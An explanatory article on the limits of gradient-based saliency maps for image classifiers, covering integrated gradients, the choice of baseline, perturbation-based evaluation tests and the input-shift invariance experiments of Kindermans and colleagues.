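# Limits of gradient-based saliency maps: the choice of baseline, unnatural perturbed images and explanations of a single input

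## How gradient-based saliency maps are computed

A saliency map is an image-shaped array of numbers that measure how important each pixel is to a model's output. Researchers and engineers use these maps to explain image classifiers, neural networks that score an image against each label on a fixed list. For example, if a network grades a photograph of a retina as showing diabetic eye disease, the map should show a doctor which spots in the photograph led to the grade. Many methods for computing saliency maps use gradients, the derivatives of a label's score with respect to the pixels, because the software that trains neural networks already computes derivatives and can supply these with little extra computation.

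### The gradient map

A classifier receives a picture as a vector of numbers. For a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, this is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ with $n = 10{,}000$ entries, one brightness value per pixel. A colour picture has three entries per pixel, for red, green and blue. The classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ and predicts the class with the highest score. Most classifiers convert the raw scores into probabilities in a last step. Some researchers differentiate the raw score and others the probability. The definitions below work for both, so $F(x)$ denotes either one.

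Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the gradient map to deep image classifiers, and they motivated it with a much simpler model, a linear one:

$$F(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n + b.$$

Here the explanation is easy. Brightening pixel $i$ by one unit changes the score by $w_i$, whatever the picture, so the size of the weight measures the importance of the pixel. A deep network is nothing like linear over the whole space of pictures. But close to one particular picture $x_0$ a linear function approximates it (this is the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that linear function are the derivatives of the score at $x_0$:

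$$w_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x_0}.$$

The gradient map is these $n$ derivatives arranged in the shape of the picture. One backward pass through the network, which training also uses, computes all of them at once. For colour pictures, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value among a pixel's three channels. A high value then marks a pixel where a small change would move the class score a lot.

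There is some evidence that such maps highlight the right part of the image. Simonyan and colleagues entered them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where programs have to draw a box around an object, and got 46.4% of the test images wrong against the winner's 29.9%. That is respectable for a network trained only on labels, without boxes, although a separate colour-segmentation step helped locate the objects. The maps are also visibly noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) described the match between the maps and the regions a person would pick out as "rough at best".

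### Saturation

Noise is perhaps the lesser problem. A one-variable network from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is enough to show a worse one:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard building block of image networks, returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For $x$ below 1, the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ equals $1 - (1 - x) = x$, a line with slope 1. From $x = 1$ upward, the ReLU returns 0 and $f$ stays at 1.

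The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 2$, and since $x$ is the only variable, it must account for the whole rise. Yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so a gradient map would give $x$ no importance. The derivative is correct, because changing $x$ slightly around 2 doesn't change the output, but it fails as a measure of how much $x$ contributed to the output.

Saturation is the flattening of a model's output near an input, which makes the gradient small even for features the model relies on. It could arise in a real classifier because a probability that is already close to 1 can barely increase. Sundararajan and colleagues blame saturation for gradient maps that highlight irrelevant parts of an image, such as their map for a photograph of a fireboat.

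### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues address this by collecting gradients along a path from a baseline $x'$ to the input, instead of only at the input. The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of information. They justify using one by arguing that when people assign blame, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause. For image networks, they use an all-black image as the baseline.

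Integrated gradients (IG) moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each pixel has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The model receives the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the actual picture at $\alpha = 1$. With a black baseline, the inputs in between are dimmed copies of the picture, with a tenth of its brightness at $\alpha = 0.1$ and half at $\alpha = 0.5$. The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to pixel $i$ along this path. IG multiplies that slope by the pixel's distance from its baseline value to get the pixel's attribution, which is its share of the change in the model's output and can be positive or negative.

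The method works as intended on the saturated network. With baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is therefore $\tfrac12$, and the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which equals the full rise in the output.

That agreement is no accident, and the reason takes two lines. Write $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the output along the line. By the chain rule,

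$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $F(x) - F(x')$ on the left and the sum of all the attributions on the right:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the network's score for the input and its score for the baseline. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one molecule's score and all other pairs −3%. Such percentages are easiest to interpret when the baseline's score is close to zero, because the attributions then add up to roughly the output itself.

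The two-line proof assumes a smooth function, but networks built from ReLUs have kinks. The 2017 paper's condition, that the function be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, is too weak. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, gave the counterexample of Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. They then proved completeness under conditions that fit common networks, namely that the function has bounded steepness and the line does not run along a kink.

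### The finite sum and the completeness check

In practice a program usually approximates the integral. It evaluates the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points on the line and averages:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For the saturated network, $m = 1$ uses only the gradient at the input itself, so the answer is 0 because of saturation, as before. With $m = 5$ the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the slope is 1 at two of them, and the sum gives $2 \times \tfrac25 = 0.8$. With $m = 25$ it gives 0.96. By completeness, the total should be 1, so the shortfall is known without computing the exact integral. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend choosing $m$ by comparing the sum of the attributions with $F(x) - F(x')$ and taking more steps if the two disagree. They found that 20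 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of this difference. A translation network, which they describe as highly nonlinear, needed 100 to 1,000.

The number of steps needed depends on how fast the network's gradient changes along the line. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate error bound by summing, over all steps, half the gradient's rate of change times the squared step length. With $m$ equal steps, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, so halving the error takes about twice the computation.

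*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the completeness gap of an $m$-step sum equals the error of the numerical integration. A small gap therefore shows that the total is numerically accurate, but not that the baseline is suitable, since any baseline gives a small gap when $m$ is large enough. The attributions of individual pixels may also be inaccurate, because their errors can cancel in the total.

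### Other paths, and the axioms

Nothing in the proof of completeness needed a straight line. Let $\gamma(t)$ be any smooth route with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. The corresponding path method assigns to pixel $i$

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\, dt,$$

and the same argument shows that these attributions also add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. IG is the straight-line case. The route decides how the total is divided, and Lerma and Lucas have a neat picture of this for the function $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. Draw the route inside the unit square. The attribution to $x_1$ is the area under it and the attribution to $x_2$ is the area above it. A straight diagonal gives ½ to each. A route along the bottom edge and then up the right-hand side gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, and the opposite corner reverses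 the verdict. The total is 1 every time.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the diagonal path with axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution method ought to have. They did not think experiments could settle such questions, because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate artefacts of altering the picture from the faults of the model and those of the attribution method.

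Sensitivity, the axiom that the gradient map violates, requires a nonzero attribution for a feature if the baseline and input differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. A companion rule requires zero attribution for any feature on which the function does not depend. Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for two networks that return the same output on every input, even if their internal structures differ. Gradients satisfy this requirement automatically. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two rival methods of the time, do not, because they pass finite differences back through the layers instead of derivatives, and the chain rule fails for finite differences. Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features if swapping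 them never changes the function's output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

The 2017 paper argued in two steps that these axioms lead to IG, but both steps turned out to have gaps. The first step was that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the rule about unused features. The second was that the straight line is the only path that respects symmetry.

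The first step uses a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a shared project among its users. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) pointed out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the theorem assumes costs never fall as demand grows, whereas a classifier's score can rise or fall as its inputs increase. Without that assumption, a path that doubles back also satisfies the axioms, and the theorem does not cover it. They added an axiom that if the output never falls when a feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value, no attribution may be negative. With this axiom, the only methods that qualify are averages over monotone paths, on which each pixel's value moves in one direction only.

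On the second step, Lerma and Lucas observed that the symmetry axiom applies to two features only if they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline. They gave a curved path that always satisfies the axiom, which makes the uniqueness claim false as stated. They called this counterexample artificial and saw no reason to give up straight lines because of it.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired this part by requiring that attributions not depend on the units of the inputs. For example, converting one input from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusting the model to match, must not change the attributions. When every pixel differs from its baseline value, each pixel can be rescaled separately until the baseline is 0 everywhere and the input is 1 everywhere. All features are then equal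 at each end of the path, so symmetry applies to every pair of them and the path has to be the diagonal. Undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into the straight line from baseline to input.

The straight line is thus well justified among single monotone paths, but averages over several paths are harder to exclude. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged from the outset that some of these averages also satisfy all the axioms of their 2017 paper. One is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over all possible orders. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, IG attributes the whole output to $x_1$, which is the smaller value all along the line, while the Shapley value attributes ½ to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either method. Their practical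 objections to the Shapley value were the computation it required and the odd mixtures of baseline and input on which it evaluates the model. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved that other sets of axioms do single out IG even against such averages. One set includes proportionality, which requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. They admit that this requirement seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models.

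These theorems take the baseline $x'$ as given and determine only the path from it to the input. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) show how the choice of baseline changes the attributions, again using $x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, IG attributes ½ to each feature. With $(1,0)$, it attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, because $x_1$ doesn't change along the path. For the same reason, IG with a black baseline attributes nothing to a black pixel, however the model uses it.

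Sundararajan and colleagues advised choosing a baseline that has a score near zero and carries no signal. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because an image of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed disturbance can have a zero score for "elephant" or any other label. By their own account, an image of pure noise meets this standard as well as a black one does, so the advice rules out some baselines but does not determine which to use. Nine years later, *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) still describes IG as a "gold standard" and names dependence on the baseline as its most notable practical limitation.

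### Noisy copies, removed pixels and unfamiliar inputs

SmoothGrad (Smilkov et al.) adds independent Gaussian noise to each of $N$ copies of the input and averages the resulting gradient maps: $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} M(x + \varepsilon_j)$, where $M$ is the gradient map and $\varepsilon_j$ is the noise added to copy $j$.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined the deletion and insertion tests, which score a finished saliency map. The deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with the highest-ranked, and gives a better score the faster the class probability falls. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred canvas and gives a better score the faster the probability rises.

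Dimming a photograph, adding noise to it and painting pixels grey are content-blind perturbations, changes that follow a fixed rule regardless of what the image shows. They easily produce out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the model's training data, and training does not constrain the model's output or gradients on such inputs. Sarpong and Commey say that images on the early part of the line from a black baseline to the input are out-of-distribution. A realistic baseline does not guarantee realistic inputs along the line. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), the line between two physically possible states can pass through states with no physical meaning.

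### Where the weaknesses enter

IG maps change with the baseline, which enters the formula twice, as the start of the line and in the factor $x_i - x'_i$.

Some saliency methods and tests run the model on altered copies of the original image. Integrated gradients uses dimmed copies along the line from the baseline to the image, SmoothGrad uses noisy copies, and deletion and insertion tests use partly erased copies. These alterations ignore the image's content and produce pictures unlike any in the model's training data.

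A map computed at one input may also give little information about local behaviour, meaning how the output changes as the input moves within a stated neighbourhood. This weakness arises in the last step of the computation, which reduces a derivative at one point, or a sum along one line, to a single number per pixel.

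## A black baseline on an ImageNet classifier

By 2020 a black image had become the usual baseline for IG on photographs, though few researchers had studied how it affected the maps. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined this in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, using Inception V4, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large public image collection. The network's top prediction is correct for over 80% of the validation images. They computed IG maps for four photographs that it classified correctly, using 500 steps from the black image to each photograph. Two of the maps look odd. The goldfinch map highlights the green background, and the killer whale map leaves out the black parts of the whale.

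### Why black pixels get nothing

The black parts of the whale are missing from the map because of the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the IG formula. For a black pixel and a black baseline, this factor is zero, so the attribution is zero however large the integral is. A white baseline does the same to white pixels. In a colour picture this applies to each channel separately, so with a black baseline a pure red pixel gets its whole attribution from the red channel. Sturmfels and colleagues built a figure in which the reader picks a baseline colour from the photograph, and pixels of that colour drop out of the map even when they belong to the main object. Erion, Janizek and colleagues had already noted the missing black pixels on the same network in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019).

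A black baseline also puts nearly black pixels at a disadvantage. On a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a pixel's distance from the baseline equals its brightness, so a pixel at 0.05 needs an average gradient 18 times as large as a pixel at 0.9 to get the same attribution.

Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical example of the problem. Suppose a model has correctly learned from health records that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Setting every baseline value to zero makes a blood sugar level of 0, which no patient could survive, stand for missing information. If a patient's record does show 0, the model predicts a high risk, but IG gives blood sugar an attribution of exactly 0 because the value matches the baseline.

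### The baseline also moves the other attributions

A careful user might decide to live with this: remember that black pixels are missing from the map and trust the rest. Unfortunately the rest depends on the baseline as well. The earlier example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, lets one work out by how much. Start the line at a general baseline $(a, b)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which rises evenly from $b$ to 1 along the line and so averages $(1+b)/2$. Feature $x_1$ itself travels a distance $1-a$. Doing the same for $x_2$ gives

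$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \frac{(1-a)(1+b)}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \frac{(1-b)(1+a)}{2}.$$

| Baseline $(a,b)$ | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,\,0)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $(0,\,1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $(0.5,\,0)$ | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

The baseline value of $x_1$ is 0 in the first two rows. Only the baseline value of $x_2$ changes, yet the attribution to $x_1$ doubles. The third row differs from the first only in the baseline value of $x_1$, and the attribution to $x_2$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In a photograph, changing the baseline values of the pixels behind the whale can therefore change the attributions to the whale's white patches.

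Neither completeness nor the advice to pick a baseline with a score near zero reveals the problem. Each of the three rows adds up to $f(1,1) - f(a,b) = 1$, and $f$ is exactly zero at all three baselines.

### Baselines that vary from pixel to pixel

With any single-colour baseline, pixels of that colour receive no attribution. Sturmfels and colleagues therefore tried four baselines that are not a single colour, but each has its own bias.

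The maximum-distance baseline is the valid image farthest from the photograph, measured by the sum of absolute differences between pixel values. Each of its values is 1 where the photograph's value is below one half and 0 otherwise. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is then never smaller than 0.5 in size, so no pixel gets zero attribution merely because it matches the baseline. But this baseline is a stark negative of the photograph, in which a black whale becomes a white one with the same outline. Because it contains so much information about the photograph, attributions measured from it no longer compare the photograph with a lack of information.

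Blurring the photograph seems closer to what people mean by missing information, and Sturmfels and colleagues took the idea from earlier work by Fong and Vedaldi. A blurred baseline is biased towards fine detail, because each blurred pixel is a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes and gets little attribution. Blurring should not help much with the whale, because the average deep inside a large black flank is also black, and the factor is again close to zero unless the blur is very wide.

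Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024) point out in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* another problem with blur. To make networks more robust, engineers often train them on blurred or otherwise altered copies of the images, and such a network can be at least as confident about the blurred baseline as about the photograph. By completeness, the attributions add up to the network's confidence about the photograph minus its confidence about the baseline, which is then about zero or negative.

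A uniform noise baseline draws every value at random from the valid range. It doesn't systematically reduce the attributions of any one colour, but it does reduce those of individual pixels whose baseline value happens to be close to their own. A random value has a 10% chance of landing within 0.05 of a mid-grey pixel's value, so in a grey picture of 10,000 such pixels, about 1,000 would have their attributions sharply reduced for reasons unrelated to the network. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) add in *XRAI* that the map changes with every run, because each run draws new noise. A tutorial from the software company Seldon, *Integrated gradients for a ResNet model trained on Imagenet dataset*, runs IG on a cat photograph with a black baseline and then with uniform noise, and describes the attributions as considerably different.

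The fourth option adds Gaussian noise to the photograph, as SmoothGrad does, and uses the noisy copy as the baseline. The size of $x_i - x'_i$ is then the size of the noise at that pixel. A black pixel can get credit, but the amount again depends on chance. If the noise is weak, the whole line from the baseline to the photograph stays close to the photograph, and saturation can become a problem again.

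Averaging the saliency maps over many draws of either kind of noise makes the result depend less on any single draw, and one can average over training images in the same way. With either method, one still has to choose which distribution to draw the baselines from.

Choi and colleagues looked for these biases with ImageNet-C, a set of deliberately corrupted ImageNet photographs. With a blurred baseline, IG failed to pick out meaningful features in blurred photographs. With a noise baseline, it gave very different scores to neighbouring pixels of the same object in noisy photographs. They argue that such biases come from the baseline, not the network. Their evidence here is a set of example images, so it shows what kind of error to expect but not how often it happens.

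### An ablation test without a winner

Sturmfels and colleagues wanted a way to compare the many candidate baselines. They used handwritten digits to show that it is dangerous to choose the baseline whose map best outlines the object. In each image, they set the brightness of the top left corner to $255 \times y/9$, where $y$ is the digit, so that the corner alone identified the class. The trained network was over 99% accurate, and removing the corner confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. A plain edge detector, which uses no information about the network, produced the map that looked right to a human eye, because it traced the digit. A person who chooses baselines by appearance would likewise prefer a map that traces the digit to one that shows the network's reliance on the corner.

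So they turned to ablation, a form of the deletion test. They took 1,000 correctly classified images and computed maps with each baseline, using 500 samples per map. Then they removed the highest-ranked pixels and tracked the logit (the raw score) of the true class as a fraction of its original value. They removed pixels in two ways, by replacing them with a mean value and by blurring them. As a control, they also ranked the pixels at random.

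Uniform noise and averaging over training images beat most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring. In a second version of the test, Sturmfels and colleagues located the centre of mass of each map and removed a box around it. All the baselines performed about equally in this version, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. They suspect this is because photographers put the object in the middle, which is also where the centre of mass of random noise lies.

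They did not name a best baseline, for reasons that seem good. The blur baseline did well in a test that blurred pixels, which suggests that a baseline scores better when it and the test represent missing pixels in the same way. They wondered whether uniform noise would gain from a test that replaced pixels with noise, but did not run one. The comparison may also have been uneven, because 500 samples are plenty for a constant baseline but possibly too few for one that averages over many images, and they had chosen the blur width and noise level somewhat arbitrarily. Most importantly, a partly erased photograph is an out-of-distribution input, so the logit may fall because the picture is unusual rather than because important pixels are missing. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) later supported their caution, finding that deletion rankings depend too much on the replacement value to be reliable.

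There was also no correct map to compare against, because nobody knew which pixels Inception V4 used to identify the goldfinch. IG is meant to find those pixels.

### How far the defence of black goes

Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline to have a near-zero score and contain no signal, so that whatever appears in the map should be a property of the input and not of the baseline. Black and noise images both meet these conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues slightly prefer black because it may give cleaner pictures of edges.

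If black stands for absence, a black pixel is a missing feature, and the method should give it zero attribution so that the map doesn't highlight missing features. Sturmfels and colleagues grant this point, and sometimes it is plainly right. Photographs of the retina, for example, usually have a black surround where the camera recorded nothing, and a map is better if it gives the surround no attribution.

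The argument holds only if black pixels carry no information, but in dark objects they do carry information. Kapishnikov and colleagues ran IG with a black baseline on a photograph of a black beetle. The centre of the beetle got no attribution, while bright pixels in the background did. Choi and colleagues found the same failure in photographs with altered brightness or saturation, where IG missed the dark hull of a boat and the top of a boot. The documentation of Alibi, an open-source library of explanation methods, warns about a classifier that tells day from night. Darkness is probably the best evidence for night, but IG with a black baseline gives it no attribution. The same problem arises with the doctored digits, because the formula $255 \times y/9$ makes the corner black for the digit 0. IG with a black baseline would have to give zero attribution to the patch that encodes the answer.

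A small function shows what happens to the missing credit. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (1 - x_1)\,x_2,$$

which is high only if pixel 1 is dark and pixel 2 is bright, like a detector for a black beetle on a pale leaf. Take the input $(0,1)$, where $f = 1$. Both pixels are necessary: brighten the first fully or darken the second fully, and the output falls to 0. From a black baseline $(0,0)$, only $x_2$ moves. Its derivative is $1 - x_1 = 1$ all the way, so it gets an attribution of 1 and the dark pixel gets 0. From a white baseline $(1,1)$, only $x_1$ moves. It travels $-1$ with a derivative of $-1$, so the dark pixel gets 1 and the bright one 0.

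Completeness requires a total of 1 in both cases, so any attribution one pixel cannot receive goes to the other. The attribution that the beetle does not receive from IG may therefore end up on the leaf, which would fit what Kapishnikov and colleagues saw. Both baselines are blank, score exactly zero and satisfy every condition that Sundararajan and colleagues set, but they give opposite attributions.

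Kapishnikov and colleagues responded by using both black and white baselines. A pixel's distances from black and from white always add up to 1, since $|x_i - 0| + |x_i - 1| = 1$ for any brightness between 0 and 1, so no brightness is at a disadvantage overall. Averaging the two maps for the function above gives each pixel a sensible ½. On the beetle photograph, the combined map covers both dark and bright pixels. This simple repair deals with the worst failure. But Sturmfels and colleagues ask which colours any such average should include and why, and black and white are special only in being the two ends of the scale.

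Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, object more generally to using a blank image as the baseline, because an image that looks meaningless to a person may not be neutral for the network. They would require a baseline to lie on the boundary between the network's classes. They also cite several studies, in fields from brain imaging to geoscience, in which different baselines led to very different attributions.

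### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The Distill study is old, as is the network it used, and it reported its results as curves and example maps. The more recent *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the baseline's effect numerically by running IG on 500 ImageNet images with ResNet18, a small convolutional network. It scored the maps by DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better. An all-zero baseline scored 0.156, the mean colour 0.272 and a blurred copy of the image 0.304. Changing only the baseline, from all-zero to blurred, almost doubled the score.

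They also tested Guided IG, a rival method that replaces the straight line with a path chosen to avoid steep gradients. It scored 0.254 with the zero baseline. Giving ordinary IG a mean-colour baseline therefore improved the score more than switching to Guided IG did, which suggests that the results of some published comparisons between methods may depend a good deal on the baseline. However, DiffID has the same weaknesses as deletion and insertion tests, and it measures the quality of maps rather than how much they differ from each other.

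In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) computed IG maps for each image from six baselines: black, white, the median colour, the mean colour of the image's corners and two random ones. They then compared a plain average of the six maps with a weighted average. A baseline received more weight if masking only a few of the top-ranked pixels in its map halved the model's score. Weighting improved deletion scores by 19% to 36% across seven networks, including the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another.

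If the six maps had been alike, the weights would have made no difference, so the gain is indirect evidence that different baselines produce different maps on these networks too. The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because Tran and colleagues used pixel masking both to choose the weights and to judge the result. On a separate measure, the overlap between the top-ranked pixels and the outline of the object, the improvement was smaller, at 6% to 19%.

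*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) makes the widest comparison, with twelve baselines on EVA-02, a vision transformer, and ResNet101, a larger relative of ResNet18. It tests the paper's own variant of IG, ERIG. At each step along the line, ERIG divides the change in the model's output among the pixels with weights that depend only on the gradients. It does not use the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a black pixel can get credit even from a black baseline. The figures don't carry over to IG itself, but they help separate the effect of the factor from the effect of where the line starts.

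Without the factor, the choice of plain colour mattered little. Myana and colleagues measured the overlap between the highlighted region and the object's true outline on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing black with white lowered the overlap from 0.132 to 0.121 on EVA-02 and from 0.162 to 0.157 on ResNet101. This is consistent with the idea that the factor causes much of the trouble with plain colours in IG, although a direct test would have to run both methods on the same baselines.

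With Gaussian noise as the baseline, the overlap fell by three quarters on EVA-02, to 0.032, but only to 0.158 on ResNet101. Uniform noise lowered the overlap by 31% on EVA-02 but gave the best overlap of all twelve baselines on ResNet101. A baseline tested on one network can thus be a poor choice for another, even when both classify the same photographs.

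## Two networks that agree on every image but get different maps

The number that represents black in a network's input depends on how the images are coded. Some programs store brightness from 0 to 1, others from −1 to 1, and many subtract the average of the training images first. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built two networks that differ only in how their input is coded. The networks make the same prediction for every image, but several saliency methods produce different maps for them.

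### Cancelling the shift

The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, drawn in white on black. Network 1 takes pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It is a multilayer perceptron, a simple network in which every unit takes input from all units of the previous layer. It has three layers of 1,024 ReLU units each. After ten passes through the training data, it classified 98.3% of the digits correctly.

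Kindermans and colleagues made network 2 without any training, by copying network 1 and changing only the biases of the first layer, the constants that its units add to their weighted sums. Network 2 receives the same digits with a constant vector $m$ added to each. In the main experiment $m$ is −1 at every pixel, so black becomes −1 and white becomes 0.

In network 1, a first-layer unit with weights $w$ and bias $b_1$ computes $z = w^\top x + b_1$ before its ReLU. The matching unit in network 2 gets the bias

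$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m,$$

that is, the old bias minus the weights times the shift. For the shifted picture it computes

$$w^\top (x + m) + b_2 = w^\top x + w^\top m + b_1 - w^\top m = w^\top x + b_1,$$

which is $z$ again. All later layers are copies and receive the same numbers as before, so the two networks give identical outputs and make identical mistakes. In terms of whole functions, $f_2(u) = f_1(u - m)$ for any input $u$. Differentiating this at $u = x + m$ shows that the gradients agree too:

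$$\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial u_i}(x + m) = \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

For example, a unit with weights $(0.5,\, 0.2)$ and bias 0.1 receives a picture with one white and one black pixel, $(1, 0)$. Its output is $0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6$. Shifting both pixels by −1 turns the picture into $(0, -1)$. If the bias is raised to $0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8$ to compensate, the output is still $-0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6$.

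Implementation invariance, one of the axioms behind IG, does not cover this case because the two networks agree only after the shift. Kindermans and colleagues therefore proposed another axiom, input invariance, which says that a saliency method should mirror the model's sensitivity to transformations of the input. A shift that does not affect the model's output should leave the map unchanged.

### Which maps changed

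Besides the uniform shift of −1, Kindermans and colleagues tried one in which $m$ is an image of a checkerboard.

| Method | Uniform shift | Checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | same map | same map |
| Gradient times input | different | different |
| IG, zero baseline | different | different |
| IG, darkest-pixel baseline | same map | different |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | different | different |
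| PatternAttribution | same map | same map |

Gradient maps pass because the gradients are equal for any constant $m$. Gradient times input fails because it multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, which differs between the two networks. In the two-pixel example it gives $(0.5, 0)$ for network 1 and $(0, -0.2)$ for network 2, so the credit moves from the white pixel to the black one and changes sign.

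PatternAttribution, an earlier method by Kindermans and others, calculates its reference point from the covariance between a unit's inputs and its output, which doesn't change when a constant is added to the data. SmoothGrad gets the same result as the method it averages, so it passes the uniform-shift test with gradient maps or a black baseline and fails with a zero baseline.

The results for IG need a little more algebra. Run IG on network 2 from a baseline $x'$ to the shifted picture $x + m$, and subtract $m$ from every point on the line. The result is a line from $x' - m$ to $x$, the original picture. Network 1 has the same gradients along this line as network 2 has along the other, and the distance each pixel travels is the same, because $(x_i + m_i) - x'_i = x_i - (x'_i - m_i)$. Therefore

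$$\mathrm{IG}^{f_2}(x + m;\; x') = \mathrm{IG}^{f_1}(x;\; x' - m),$$

where the second argument is the baseline. Every IG map of network 2 is also an IG map of network 1, measured from the baseline $x' - m$.

With $x' = 0$ and $m = -1$, that baseline is 1 everywhere, which is a white image. Using the zero baseline for both networks therefore compares a black baseline for network 1 with a white one for network 2. Pixels that match the baseline get no attribution, so the black background is missing from the first map and the pure white parts of the digit are missing from the second.

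For the darkest-pixel baseline, Kindermans and colleagues filled an image with the lowest value found in the dataset. That value is 0 for network 1 and −1 for network 2, and $-1 - (-1) = 0$, so both maps use black as the baseline. This fails under the checkerboard shift, because black then has different values in different squares, and an image filled with one value corresponds to a checkerboard in the original coding. Kindermans and colleagues found the checkerboard in the maps.

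Kindermans and colleagues then replaced the checkerboard with a shift computed from a hand-drawn cat, chosen to make the map for one particular digit resemble the drawing. They kept the shift within 0.3 of zero at every pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The prediction did not change, but the cat showed up in the maps from gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and IG with either baseline. PatternAttribution was again unaffected. A person would notice a cat in the explanation of a handwritten digit, but they worried more about audio and text, where a distorted explanation may look no different from a correct one.

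### Moving the baseline with the data

The obvious reply is that the baseline is itself an input, so anyone who recodes the inputs has to recode the baseline as well. If $x'$ is the baseline for network 1, the matching baseline for network 2 is $x' + m$. Putting this into the identity gives

$$\mathrm{IG}^{f_2}(x + m;\; x' + m) = \mathrm{IG}^{f_1}(x;\; x').$$

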